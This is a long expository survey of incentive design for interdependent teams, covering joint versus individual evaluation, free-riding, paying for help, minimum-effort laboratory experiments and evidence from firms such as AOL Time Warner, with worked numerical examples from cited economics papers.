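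The principal can rule out the bad equilibrium by raising the joint bonus to 1/0.21, or 4.76, so that each agent wants to work even if the other does not. Expected pay is then 3.05, compared with 2.67 under individual evaluation. Individual evaluation avoids the bad equilibrium because working always adds 0.3 to an agent's own chance of success.

But only one agent needs the higher bonus. If the principal publicly promises one agent 4.76, that agent will work whatever the other does. The other, knowing this, will work for 2.94. The average expected payment is 2.47, so joint evaluation is again cheaper than individual evaluation, but identical agents now earn different amounts for the same work.

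Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that such inequality can be the cheapest way to reward identical agents. The rewards must all differ exactly when the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional agent who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Lecture slides with the same title (Winter, 2024) give an example with three agents whose project succeeds only if all their tasks do. A task always succeeds if its agent works and succeeds half the time otherwise, and effort costs 1. The cheapest safe bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. Equal bonuses would have to be 8 each, which raises the total from 14 to 24. Tiny differences in effort cost can decide which agent gets which bonus. If the costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the agent with the lowest cost gets the 8.

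In the two-agent example, the principal can do better still by mixing the schemes, which lowers the average to 2.27. One agent earns the individual bonus of 3.33 and works regardless of its colleague, who then works for the joint bonus of 2.94. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of a firm that observes both the team's success and an imperfect signal of each worker's effort. If the firm can rely on its workers to settle on the equilibrium it prefers, it should base every worker's pay on all this information. If it cannot, it should typically pay some workers on their individual signals alone, so that doubts about their colleagues don't deter them from working. The best candidates are the workers whose effort is easiest to observe.

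Having one agent act first while the other observes its effort can also remove the bad equilibrium. If the leader shirks, the follower will too, and the chance that both succeed drops from 0.64 to 0.09. A bonus of 1.82 is therefore enough to motivate the leader, while the follower still needs 2.94. Average expected pay is 1.52, the lowest of any scheme considered here. Fleckinger and colleagues also derive larger bonuses for agents who act later in projects with strong complementarity. The scheme requires the follower to see the leader's effort, which many agents working in parallel cannot do.

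### Agents who know more than the principal

Colleagues often see how hard the others are working when their employer does not, as when programmers read one another's code. Such agents can make deals with one another, and joint evaluation makes these deals benefit the principal.

Without spillovers, every scheme costs 2.00 per agent. If the two agents can observe each other's effort and make binding agreements about it, however, they will choose their efforts jointly. Under a joint bonus, they compare a 36 per cent chance of double success if both work with a 9 per cent chance if both shirk. A bonus of 3.70 each is enough to make them both work, and expected pay falls to 1.33 per agent. Since neither agent helps the other's project, the saving comes entirely from their ability to enforce an agreement with each other.

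Under relative evaluation, two agents who can make deals will agree to shirk and share any prizes they win by luck. Fleckinger and colleagues find that this threat raises the cost of relative evaluation even if agents cannot see each other's efforts and can only trade payments based on results. These payment-only deals never benefit the principal under any scheme.

The principal may also not know every way the agents can work. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) considers a principal who knows one way, suspects there are others, and wants the scheme that performs best in the worst case. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal, and an agent working in the known way always succeeds, at a cost to the agent of 0.25. There may also be an easy way, which costs the agent nothing but succeeds less often.

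With an individual bonus of 0.5, an agent switches to the easy way if the easy way succeeds more than half the time. In the worst case, it succeeds only slightly more than half the time, and the principal keeps half of an expected 0.5, or 0.25 per agent. If each agent instead earns the 0.5 bonus only when both succeed, agents switch at the same success rate. But once both have switched, each agent's success earns the bonus only half the time, because the other agent must also succeed, and the principal keeps 0.375 per agent. Kambhampati proves that, with two independent agents whose projects either succeed or fail, any equal-treatment scheme that is best in the worst case uses joint evaluation.

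This argument requires neither spillovers nor help between agents, but it assumes that agents settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers, so it gives no protection against the collapse of effort described above. Kambhampati also reports a result by Dai and Toikka (2022) for principals who cannot even rule out that agents influence one another's work. In that case, schemes that set agents against each other can leave the principal with nothing, and the safest choice is to pay each agent a fixed share of the value the team produces.

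### Free-riding and the budget

Fixed shares bring back free-riding. Holmstrom studied agents whose pay can depend only on total output because nobody can measure their individual contributions. If the agents must divide exactly that output among themselves, no sharing rule will lead them all to choose the efficient level of effort.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, sets out the proof. Suppose everyone is making the efficient effort, and one agent slackens enough to lower output by a small amount, say 1. At the efficient level, the last unit of output takes effort worth as much as the unit itself, so the agent saves effort worth about 1. To deter this slackening, the pay rule must cut the agent's pay by at least 1. But nobody can tell who slackened, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much. In a team of $n$ agents, total pay must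 therefore fall by at least $n$ when output falls by 1, and a rule that always pays out exactly the output cannot do this.

Letting an outsider keep the money that the agents fail to earn solves this problem. In the two-agent model of own and shared effort, with $k = 0.3$, efficient effort produces an output of 2.87 and costs each agent 0.76. A principal could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 2.87 and nothing if it falls short. Each agent will then do its part if its colleague does, and the principal keeps 0.87. Alchian and Demsetz argued for a principal who monitors the agents, but Holmstrom's principal only has to observe output and be willing to withhold everyone's pay. This may explain why outsiders own so many firms.

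Under such a threat, both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can profitably reach the target alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that withholding pay does not generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. Among rules that pay out the whole output, Rasmusen finds that the most widely effective is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every agent except one when output is low.

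The table gives the surplus in the two-agent model with $b = 0.5$ to compare the loss from free-riding with the loss from neglected shared effort.

| What each agent receives | $k = 0.3$ | $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sub-goal result | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of total output | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Its own sub-goal result and half of the shared benefit $B$ | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| The whole of total output | 1.36 | 1.63 |

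When two agents split all output equally, each puts half as much effort into its own sub-goal, which lowers the surplus from that work from 1 to 0.75. The agents also start to make shared effort, which adds a surplus of 0.23 at $k = 0.3$ and 0.31 at $k = 0.6$. This gain exceeds the loss only if $k$ is above about 0.38. The trade-off gets worse as teams grow. When ten agents split their output equally, each receives a tenth of what it adds, and the group obtains only 19 per cent of the surplus available from work on sub-goals.

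It is better to split only the shared benefit and let each agent keep all of its own result. This costs no more than an equal split, since total pay again equals total output, and agents keep their full incentives on their sub-goals. However, the principal must be able to measure the shared benefit separately, which the invoicing company could do by counting wrong invoices.

Crediting each agent with all of the output makes it weigh every effort as the group would, which produces the largest possible surplus. But Fleckinger and colleagues note that full credit means paying out the proceeds once for each agent. At $k = 0.6$, the two agents produce 4.19 and the company owes them 8.38. It could recover the difference by charging each agent an entry fee of 2.09, but few employees could afford that. Once they had paid, the company would still lose 1 for every further unit of output, so it would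 be better off if the program failed.

When a software agent is trained, its reward is only a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust its behaviour. A developer can give the same number to two agents or two hundred at no extra expense, so *full credit* is an ordinary design choice. According to *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024), teams in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error, have traditionally shared a common reward. The budget problem returns if the agents belong to different companies that expect payment.

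Even with full credit, agents that learn from a common reward must work out how much each agent's actions contributed to it (the credit assignment problem), and they may fail to coordinate. For the all-or-nothing item that needs both agents, full credit means an agent gains by contributing once the chance that its colleague contributes exceeds one third, rather than two thirds, but if neither agent expects the other to contribute, neither will contribute.

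### Paying for help

In *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, Itoh (1991) models agents who choose separately how hard to work on their own task and how much to help with the other's. The principal can encourage help by rewarding each agent for the other's result. Itoh finds that the principal should either encourage no help, and keep a clear division of labour, or encourage a substantial amount.

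Paying for a little help is poor value when an agent's tasks compete for its attention. Suppose how tired a programmer gets depends on her total hours, and the last hour on her own module earns her 20. She will not help with the tax module until an hour there also earns her 20. A smaller bonus produces no help, but it makes her pay depend on how the tax module turns out, and a programmer who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. Itoh (1991) describes this in a companion paper, *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, as a fixed cost of risk-bearing. The principal should incur it only to get a good deal of help.

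The conclusion changes if a first hour of help is almost no burden to an agent, perhaps because it is a break from monotonous work. Itoh shows that the principal should then make both agents share responsibility for both tasks, provided that luck on one task is independent of luck on the other and extra effort on each brings diminishing returns. Agents who receive help do free-ride by easing off, but the hours they drop are their most tiring, which the principal had to pay the most to motivate. The principal saves more in pay than it loses from the reduced effort.

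Rewarding help is incompatible with relative evaluation, under which agents may even sabotage one another. Itoh finds that which one the principal should choose depends on how strongly luck on the two tasks is correlated. Below a certain level of correlation the principal should pay for help, and above it the principal should compare the agents, even if some sabotage results. If agents are about equally hard to motivate on the two tasks and the principal cannot prevent sabotage, paying for help is better at any level of correlation.

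Sometimes the principal can get more shared effort by paying less for other work. In a 1991 article, Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well. Strongly rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Suppose a programmer divides her day between her own module and the shared state, with the same rising costs as in the two-agent model. She is paid nothing for shared effort, but values each unit at 0.5 because she cares about the finished program. Without a bonus for her module, she spends three quarters of the day on the shared state. A bonus of 0.5 per unit of work on her module reduces this to half the day, a bonus of 1 to a quarter, and a bonus of 1.5 to nothing.

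Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore recommend grouping tasks by how well the principal can measure them, so that an agent with poorly measured tasks can work for a flat salary. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, points out that this relies on agents who will do some work without a reward. Corts drops that assumption and finds a different use for joint evaluation.

In Corts's example, two salespeople serve two customers, and each customer needs both selling and aftercare. The company sees only its sales to each customer. Suppose these figures reflect selling twice as strongly as they should. If each salesperson handles one customer, one commission rate has to cover both activities, and at the best rate she does 20 per cent too much selling and 40 per cent too little aftercare. If one salesperson sells to both customers and the other provides all the aftercare, the company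 can set a separate rate for each person and get the right amount of both. The surplus rises from 1.8 to 2.0, although neither person's effort makes the other's more productive. But each salesperson's pay then depends on luck with two customers. If the sales figures reflect both activities fairly and the salespeople dislike risk, individual accountability is better.

### When only the final result is visible

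Sometimes a principal can see only whether the whole project succeeded, not what each agent contributed. For example, the sender of a data packet over the internet knows whether it arrived, but not how much priority each router gave it. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) studies such cases, which it calls "combinatorial agency". To make an agent work, the principal must promise it a bonus for success equal to its effort cost divided by the amount its effort adds to the project's chance of success.

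A project's technology determines how its success depends on the agents' tasks. Under AND, the project succeeds only if every agent's task succeeds, and under OR, one successful task is enough. Suppose there are two agents, each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.2 if not, and effort costs 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if both, one or neither work | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.96, 0.84, 0.36 |
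| Bonus for each agent if both are to work | 2.08 | 8.33 |
| Bonus for a single agent if only one is to work | 8.33 | 2.08 |

Under AND, the principal should motivate both agents if success is worth more than about 4.4, and neither otherwise. Under OR, it should motivate one agent once success is worth about 3.6, but the second only once success is worth about 119. If the principal could observe effort and pay only its cost, the second agent would be worth employing once success was worth about 8.3. Between 8.3 and 119, the second agent sits idle because the bonus needed to stop it from free-riding is more than its work is worth.

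Zuo (2024), in *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production*, finds the same contrast when the principal offers agents shares of their output. If nothing is produced unless everyone works, every agent needs a share. In an example with two agents whose contributions add up, which Zuo calls perfect substitutes, the best contract gives one agent two thirds of the output and the other nothing. The best equal split would earn the principal half as much.

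Babaioff and colleagues assume that the principal can suggest an equilibrium and that the agents will follow it. This matters under AND because an agent whose colleague shirks would gain only 0.25 from working for the bonus of 2.08. The low price of joint evaluation under AND therefore depends on the agents trusting one another.

Free-riding can disappear when complementarity is most extreme. *The O-ring theory of the firm* (Rauh, 2018) models production in which a single failure ruins everything, as a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If any agent shirks, output is zero and nobody earns a bonus, so a shirker cannot benefit from the others' work even if the principal sees only the team's output.

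Joint evaluation still becomes expensive as such a team grows. Each agent can lose its bonus through bad luck anywhere in the chain, and agents who dislike risk want more pay to bear it. In Rauh's main example, an agent's satisfaction is the square root of its pay. If each such agent has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a mishap and effort lowers satisfaction by one unit, an agent judged on its own output needs an expected payment of 1.11, while an agent in a team of ten judged only on the team's output needs 2.87. Rauh concludes that firms which can measure individual output will tend to be larger, with weaker incentives. Measuring each agent's output can therefore be valuable even where nobody can free-ride.

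### Where joint evaluation disappoints

In the analytical model of *Are Joint Performance Measures Complements or Substitutes for Good Team Players?*, the better a firm's employees are at collaborating, the more its owners gain from rewarding individual rather than team performance. Joint evaluation therefore helps most when a team collaborates poorly, because it compensates for that weakness.

This seems to conflict with the two-agent model, in which splitting output beats individual evaluation only when complementarity is strong. Whether it does depends on what makes someone a good collaborator. If good collaborators do shared work unprompted, rewarding it adds little. At $k = 0.3$, a group that would otherwise do no shared work gains 0.36 from full credit for the shared benefit, while a group whose members already behave as though they received half credit gains only 0.12. If good collaborators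 are people whose shared work achieves more, rewarding them jointly is still better in the two-agent model.

Kretschmer and Puranam warn that joint evaluation can also do harm when agents want to help but do not know how. Suppose that in the two-agent model $k = 0$, both agents get full credit, and they choose their shared effort as if all of it were useful. If more than half of it is wasted, for example because each programmer converts her dates to a format the other has just abandoned, the group loses more from the effort than it gains. The group would have been better off under individual evaluation, because the agents would have made no shared effort. Agreeing on a date format would make the existing bonus work, whereas a larger bonus would only add to the waste.

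## Laboratory experiments with people

When efforts are strong complements, a group can settle into a good or a bad equilibrium, and theorists often cannot predict which. Experimenters have tried to find out by putting people in such groups and paying them according to their choices.

### Minimum-effort games

In a minimum-effort game, each player's payoff depends on her own effort and on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. It is the weakest-link rule in its plainest form. The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. After every round they learned the lowest choice in the group and then played again. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation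 of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the payoff rule. In cents, player $i$ earned

$$60 + 20 \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 10\, e_i .$$

If all players choose 7, each earns 130 cents. If all choose 1, each earns 70. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 10, because she makes a high effort but gets the result of a low one. Any level from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if all players choose it.

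Free-riding loses money in this game because a player who chooses one level below the rest saves 10 cents in effort costs but loses 20 cents in pay. Everyone earns the most when all players choose 7, so the only reason to choose a lower level is fear that someone else will.

That fear was enough to bring effort down. The students' first choices varied widely, so the lowest choice held down everyone's pay, and those who had chosen more cut back. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students were choosing level 1, by then the most common choice in every group.

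Pairs did much better, but only when the partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of players reached level 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

Probability explains part of the difference between large groups and pairs. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 rather than 1 earns her 60 cents more if they all choose 7 and 60 cents less otherwise, so she needs at least a 50 per cent chance that they all will. With one partner, that is simply the chance that he chooses 7, but with 14 colleagues who decide independently, she has to think each of them 95 per cent likely to do so.

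This calculation is the same whether or not a pair stays together, so it cannot explain why only the fixed pairs raised their choices. A player with a fixed partner has a further reason to choose 7. Her partner can work out from the announced minimum that his lower choice is limiting their earnings, and if he then raises it to match hers, she earns more in every later round.

The students understood the game. In another treatment, Van Huyck and colleagues removed the charge of 10 cents per level of effort. In the first round 84 per cent of the students chose level 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent had reached it. The experimenters then restored the charge, and within five rounds 84 per cent of the same students were down to level 1.

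Even a group whose members are all paid for the common result can therefore fail, but how far its effort falls depends on how extreme the complementarity is. In a companion experiment that Crawford also describes, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort, which one lazy member hardly affects, was higher, and each lost money by straying from the median. Nearly all of these groups also got stuck, but at their first-round median rather than at the lowest effort.

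### Getting a group unstuck

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, first got groups stuck at low effort and then tried to raise it with money. Students in Barcelona or Cleveland were assigned to "firms" of four employees that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each round paid an employee 200 experimental pesetas, worth a fifth of a cent each, minus 5 for every hour she worked, plus a bonus for every hour worked by whoever in the firm worked the fewest.

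The bonus rate started at 6 pesetas. At that rate, employees earned 240 pesetas each if they all worked 40 hours and 200 if they all did nothing. An employee who worked 40 hours while a colleague did nothing earned zero. By the tenth round, at least one employee did nothing in 45 of the 58 firms.

The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. Of the 38 stuck firms that got a higher rate, 27 had moved off zero by the twentieth round, and in 15 of these all four employees worked the full 40 hours. Firms whose rate stayed at 6 did not improve.

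Larger raises worked no better than small ones. All four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 stuck firms whose rate went up to 14, and in 8 of the 14 whose rate went up to 8 or 10. Judging by the incentives alone, larger raises should have worked better. An employee who goes from zero to 10 hours risks 50 pesetas whatever the rate, but if the other three do the same, she gains 30 at a rate of 8 and 90 at a rate of 14. Brandts and Cooper argue that the raise mattered mainly as a signal. All four employees learned of it at the same time, which gave each a reason to expect more from the others.

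After each round, employees could also see all four effort levels, though not who had chosen which, so they could notice when someone jumped to 40 hours and follow. Brandts and Cooper found that firms were much less likely to recover in related sessions where employees saw only the lowest level.

Raising the rate temporarily sometimes had a lasting effect. In ten firms, the experimenters raised it to 14 for ten rounds and then returned it to 6. Eight of these firms had a minimum above zero just before the cut. Afterwards, two stayed at 40 hours throughout, two slipped and recovered, and four ended lower. Brandts and Cooper conclude that a principal can use "shock therapy" and then stop paying for it. The support for this is thin, because only four of the eight firms held or recovered their effort. The large groups in Texas also fell straight back once effort was no longer free, so a manager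 of four people has better grounds for trying a temporary raise than a manager of fifteen.

*It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005) studied the same kind of firm in a later experiment, where managers could raise the bonus and send messages to employees. Without any intervention, the firms invariably slid into low effort. The study found that messages were more effective than changes in the bonus, and that the best messages were simple. The manager asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were well paid. This fits the idea that a raise works as a signal, since a manager can use a message to tell employees what to expect of one another without paying a bonus.

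### Dividing effort between one's own work and helping

Players in a minimum-effort game choose only one kind of effort, so these games cannot show how people divide their time between their own sub-goal and a colleague's. Records from real workplaces seldom show this either, because they rarely contain information on effort and leave out help and sabotage (Dutcher, 2024, *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*).

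Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, let 108 students in Cologne make this choice directly. Each student belonged to a team of three and chose how much effort to put into her own output, from 0 to 40, and how much help to give both colleagues equally, from −40 to 40. Negative help was sabotage and lowered both colleagues' output. Effort, help and sabotage all cost money at a rising rate, and luck also affected each student's output.

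The researchers varied a team bonus, which paid every member 0, 5 or 10 cents for each unit the team produced, and a prize of up to €12 for the member with the highest output. As the prize grew, they reduced the students' fixed pay to keep the total of the two constant. Each student faced one level of team bonus and made a decision for each of five prize amounts, knowing that only one decision would count.

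The table shows the average choices under four of the schemes. The last column adds a member's own effort to the help she receives from two colleagues and excludes luck.

| Pay in addition to a fixed sum | Own effort | Help to each colleague | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | −0.2 | 5.0 |
| €12 prize | 18.6 | −9.5 | −0.4 |
| 10-cent team bonus | 17.1 | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| 10-cent team bonus and €12 prize | 28.9 | 0.0 | 28.9 |

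The prize alone more than tripled people's effort, but the team produced nothing because sabotage destroyed all that the extra effort had created. The team bonus raised both effort and help. Adding the prize to the team bonus raised effort again but eliminated the help, and output fell by a quarter.

A smaller team bonus was enough to prevent most of the damage. With 5 cents per unit and the €12 prize, average help was almost zero, although a student who cared only about her own earnings should have chosen −6. Danilov and colleagues therefore recommend at least a small team bonus when an employer compares colleagues who need one another's help.

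Even with the larger bonus, the students left most of the worthwhile help undone. At 10 cents per unit and no prize, the three members together would have earned most if each had given 36 units of help. A member who cared only about her own earnings would have given 12, because she received a third of the team's bonus money. The students gave 10.8, which is the free-riding that theorists expect when three people share a bonus.

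The students were more generous with effort on their own work, averaging 17.1 when the selfish level was 8 and the best level for the team was 24. This gives some support to Foss and Lindenberg's objection that people often work for the team's goal without being paid to, though none of the extra effort went into helping. Danilov and colleagues suspect that some of the extra effort had nothing to do with the team, because the same students were also making decisions about prizes and may have carried over the habit of working hard for those.

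None of these schemes is strictly individual evaluation, since nobody earned a fixed rate for her own output. Fixed pay alone comes closest because, as under individual evaluation, helpers earn nothing for helping. Students on fixed pay gave no help on average, as the two-agent model with no credit predicts.

In *Does Relative Performance Information Lower Group Morale?*, Heursen (2019) tested whether people help each other less once they know how they rank against one another. Participants earned a piece rate for their own work and could help group members by passing on correct answers. According to Danilov and colleagues, Heursen found no systematic reduction in helping. Rankings may therefore do little to reduce helping if no money depends on them.

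### Competition inside an interdependent team

*Improving Coordination in Teams*, a recent experiment by Douthit, Hewitt and Sauciuc in *Management Science*, found that a team can produce more under relative evaluation even though its members help one another less. The usual worry about relative evaluation is that colleagues who compete will stop helping one another.

The 128 participants worked with one partner at a time for 15 periods, changing partners after each. They chose their own effort, on a scale from 20 to 30, and how much to help or hurt their partner, on a scale from −10 to 10. The work was highly interdependent. Pay depended on a comparison between teams, a comparison between the two partners, both or neither.

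In teams that did not compete with other teams, comparing the partners raised effort by 4.2 points and lowered help by 1.6. In teams that did compete, it raised effort by 1.8 points and lowered help by 1.3. Team output, which also ran from 20 to 30, rose by 1.6 points without competition between teams and by 1.1 points with it. Teams that competed and whose partners were compared produced the most, about 2.5 points more than teams with neither competition nor comparison.

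Douthit and colleagues attribute part of this gain to predictability. They measured how unsure participants were about their partners and found that comparing partners with each other reduced uncertainty about effort. It also reduced uncertainty about help when the teams were competing with other teams. In a minimum-effort game, people hold back because they fear that someone else will. A personal prize, like individual evaluation, gives each partner a reason to work regardless of what the other does, and each knows that the other has this reason too.

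The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself, because the researchers randomized the pay schemes but not the uncertainty. They estimated the role of uncertainty from its association with output. By that estimate, uncertainty accounts for a little over half of the gain in teams that also competed with other teams, but only about a tenth in teams that did not.

The result appears to contradict the one from Cologne, where a large prize lowered output whenever the team bonus was in place. The results probably differ because the Cologne teams had much help to lose through competition and little uncertainty about colleagues' effort for the prize to reduce. Their contributions added up, so nobody's effort was wasted if a colleague did little, and a unit of help was worth twice as much to the team as a unit of effort because it reached two people. In a team where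 effort is wasted unless partners match it, confidence in those partners may be worth more than the help that competition drives out. A principal who mainly wants the date format fixed is closer to the Cologne case.

### Letting colleagues divide the pay

If colleagues can see shared effort that the principal cannot, the principal might ask them who deserves the bonus. Morgan, Neckermann and Sisak (2021), in *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance*, tested this with 231 students in Rotterdam. Groups of three estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as how many litres of toothpaste people in the United Kingdom use in a year. The students worked alone for five minutes and then had ten minutes to agree on an answer.

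Some groups received a fixed €15. Others earned up to €35, depending on how accurate their estimate was, and split the money without regard to individual contributions. In the remaining groups, each member also voted privately for the colleague who had contributed more to the solution. A member with two votes received 50 per cent of the group's money, a member with one vote 30 per cent, and a member with none 20 per cent. If a group's estimate earned €21, for example, the member with two votes received €10.50 for that round and the member with none received €4.20.

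Under peer evaluation, students reported more motivation, and groups worked longer and talked more, but their answers were no more accurate. Accuracy did not differ between group pay and fixed pay either, so trying harder may help little on this task.

The votes suggest another reason. Students favoured colleagues who had spoken more often or had written down more steps, and more unusual ones, on the answer sheet, rather than those whose own estimates had been best. Nobody learned the correct answer before voting, so visible activity was the best evidence they had. Kerr's basketball players were likewise rewarded for what others could count. *Peer Evaluation and Team Performance*, the published version of the study, adds an online experiment with the same overall result. It also suggests that the longer discussions left some groups without a finished answer when time ran out.

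Corgnet (2012), in *Peer Evaluations And Team Performance*, found that using peer evaluations to split the joint profits of teams doing a real task lowered their performance. Teams of acquaintances did worse than teams of strangers. Corgnet conjectures that friends start out highly motivated and that having to grade one another undermines this motivation.

Design seems to matter, though. FernUni Schweiz's *Peer evaluations in bonus pool arrangements* summarises an experiment in which team members proposed how to divide a bonus. Under some conditions, this improved both the quality of the evaluations and the members' effort. For programmers, the method should work best on shared effort that colleagues can judge directly. The tax programmer knows whether the dates she receives are clear, but she is less able to judge whether a colleague's check prevented a fault she never saw.

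### Stakes, time and fixed rules

The cause of the Texas students' fall from level 7 to level 1 was clear because the experimenters had changed only one number in the payoff rule. But the students could earn at most about 35 dollars in two hours, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. Brandts and Cooper found that larger bonuses did no better than small ones, but their bonuses were worth at most about a dollar a round. An employee who stands to gain or lose a month's salary may care more about the amount.

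Short experiments with strangers probably exaggerate how often groups fail, since players who kept the same partner did much better than those who did not. But a long history can also make matters worse. When Brandts and Cooper waited ten more rounds before raising the bonus, stuck firms recovered slightly less well. Employees still tried higher effort, but they gave up sooner when their colleagues did not follow. Similarly, in an office where nobody has checked the dates for five years, a programmer who starts checking them may give up within a week.

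The experimenter also decides how strongly the players' efforts depend on one another, and the players cannot change this. None of the Texas students could do the work of the student who chose level 1, persuade her to choose a higher level, or replace her. People who have these options may avoid the worst outcomes of a minimum-effort game, even if their work appears to have the same structure.

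## Evidence from firms

Companies rarely record effort or help, so researchers have to infer them from sales figures and questionnaires, whereas an experimenter can observe them directly. The evidence ranges from little more than anecdote to randomised trials.

### Mergers that stayed apart

When AOL merged with Time Warner, the new company expected to profit by selling advertising packages that covered all its media. According to Dessein, Garicano and Gertner's *Organizing for Synergies* (2010), the divisions' advertising executives thwarted the plan because they thought they could get better deals on their own than from a share of central sales. An outside advertising executive told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2002 that the divisions had "no interest in working with each other". In 2009, a commentator in the same newspaper blamed the failure of Citigroup, formed from Citibank and Travelers,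 on pay based mainly on the performance of individual units rather than the whole company.

Both cases fit the theory, but they are weak tests of it. AOL Time Warner was struggling with the collapse of the internet boom, and the verdict on Citigroup appeared during a banking crisis. Both companies are also known failures, and to learn whether separate evaluation caused those failures, someone would have to count the merged companies that paid their divisions as these two did and still did well.

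One reason not to pay division heads for the success of the whole company is that doing so can weaken effort, as it does in a model by Dessein and colleagues. In the model, a company sells two products. Each has its own marketing manager, whose effort raises revenue, while a single manufacturing manager works to reduce the costs of both. The manufacturing manager can also standardise the products, for example by using the same parts in each. This saves an amount $k$, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and $K$, but the products then suit their buyers less well and bring in less revenue. In the simplest case the lost revenue is a fixed amount $D$, so the company should standardise only when $k$ exceeds $D$.

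The company cannot write this rule into a contract, because an outsider cannot tell whether two parts differ for a good reason, so it can only pay for results. Suppose the manufacturing manager receives a share $\alpha$ of any cost savings and a share $\gamma$ of revenue. She will standardise whenever $\alpha k > \gamma D$, or equivalently $k > AD$, where $A = \gamma/\alpha$. If the company judges her on costs alone, $A$ is zero and she always standardises, since the lost revenue counts only against her marketing colleagues. If $A = 1$, she always makes the right decision.

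But a revenue share also exposes her to swings in demand that she cannot control, and a manager who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. Let $v$ be the productivity of her effort, and let $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ be the variances that luck adds to costs and revenue. With risk aversion set to 1, the best shares satisfy

$$\alpha = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + \sigma_c^2 + A^2\sigma_r^2}, \qquad A = \frac{S}{S + \alpha^2\sigma_r^2}, \qquad S = \frac{D^2}{2K}.$$

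The manager's effort is $v\alpha$, so the first equation shows that she works less hard on costs as her pay becomes more closely tied to revenue. The second shows that $A$ stays below 1, so some bad standardisation remains.

For example, if $K = 10$, $D = 4$, $v^2 = 2.9$, $\sigma_c^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_r^2 = 1.8$, the company should set $A$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.67. If each product had its own manufacturing manager and standardisation were impossible, $\alpha$ would be 0.74. The shared manager standardises whenever the saving exceeds 2, but she should do so only when it exceeds 4, so she gets one decision in five wrong. The company tolerates these errors because preventing them would cost it more, in lost effort and compensation for risk, than the errors do.

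If $D$ rises to 7, the company does better to give up the synergy. Perfect decisions about standardisation would add 0.45 to expected profit, but manufacturing contributes only 2.02 with a shared manager on the best available contract, compared with 2.16 with two separate managers on strong individual incentives. Dessein and colleagues call the gap between a merger's theoretical synergies and those the merged company can achieve the "organizational discount".

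The company could also let the marketing managers veto standardisation. It can then keep everyone's incentives strong and narrow, but it forgoes any change that would raise total profit while hurting one product. The advertising executives at AOL Time Warner behaved much like managers with a veto.

Dessein and colleagues predict that mergers will fail more often if both firms had strong incentives beforehand, or if the synergies depend on many small decisions instead of one large one. They also expect companies to centralise work that is hard to measure, such as research, because strong individual incentives are impractical there anyway. The paper does not test these predictions. Its model assumes that having one manager run both manufacturing activities always produces savings, so it explains why a company might forgo a known gain but not how often such gains exist.

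### What employees report

Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, used survey answers from 839 employees at 23 Australian workplaces, most of them in manufacturing, to find out whether people help one another less when a promotion is worth more. Promotion is a form of relative evaluation, so helping a rival improves the rival's chances.

People tend to exaggerate their own helpfulness, so respondents reported how often their fellow employees refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 56 per cent answered "never". To estimate the promotion prize in each workgroup, Drago and Garvey predicted everyone's weekly earnings from schooling, occupation, length of service and similar facts. They treated earnings above the prediction as gains from past promotions, and multiplied the average gain by the proportion of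 the group who had one.

The table gives Drago and Garvey's estimates for workgroups with long average service. Each change is an increase of one standard deviation, and the figures for prizes and task variety include the indirect effects they found.

| Change | Chance of "never" refusing |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Expected promotion prize rises from $30 to $63 a week | 47.3% |
| Tasks become more varied | 55.4% |
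| Share of workers on piece rates rises from 17% to 30% | 63.2% |

Promotion prizes reduced helping less in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss targets, perhaps because the supervisor could see who was helping. They reduced it more where the work was varied. Drago and Garvey had expected this, because helping is more of a burden to someone who already has several tasks. But varied work also went with more help overall, which they had not expected. Varied work may make people better at helping, or people with many tasks may use each tool less and mind lending it less.

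Resentment over large pay differences does not seem to explain why employees helped less when prizes were larger. Employees in groups with larger prizes were absent less often, which suggests that they were working harder for themselves. Pay inequality as such also had no clear association with helping.

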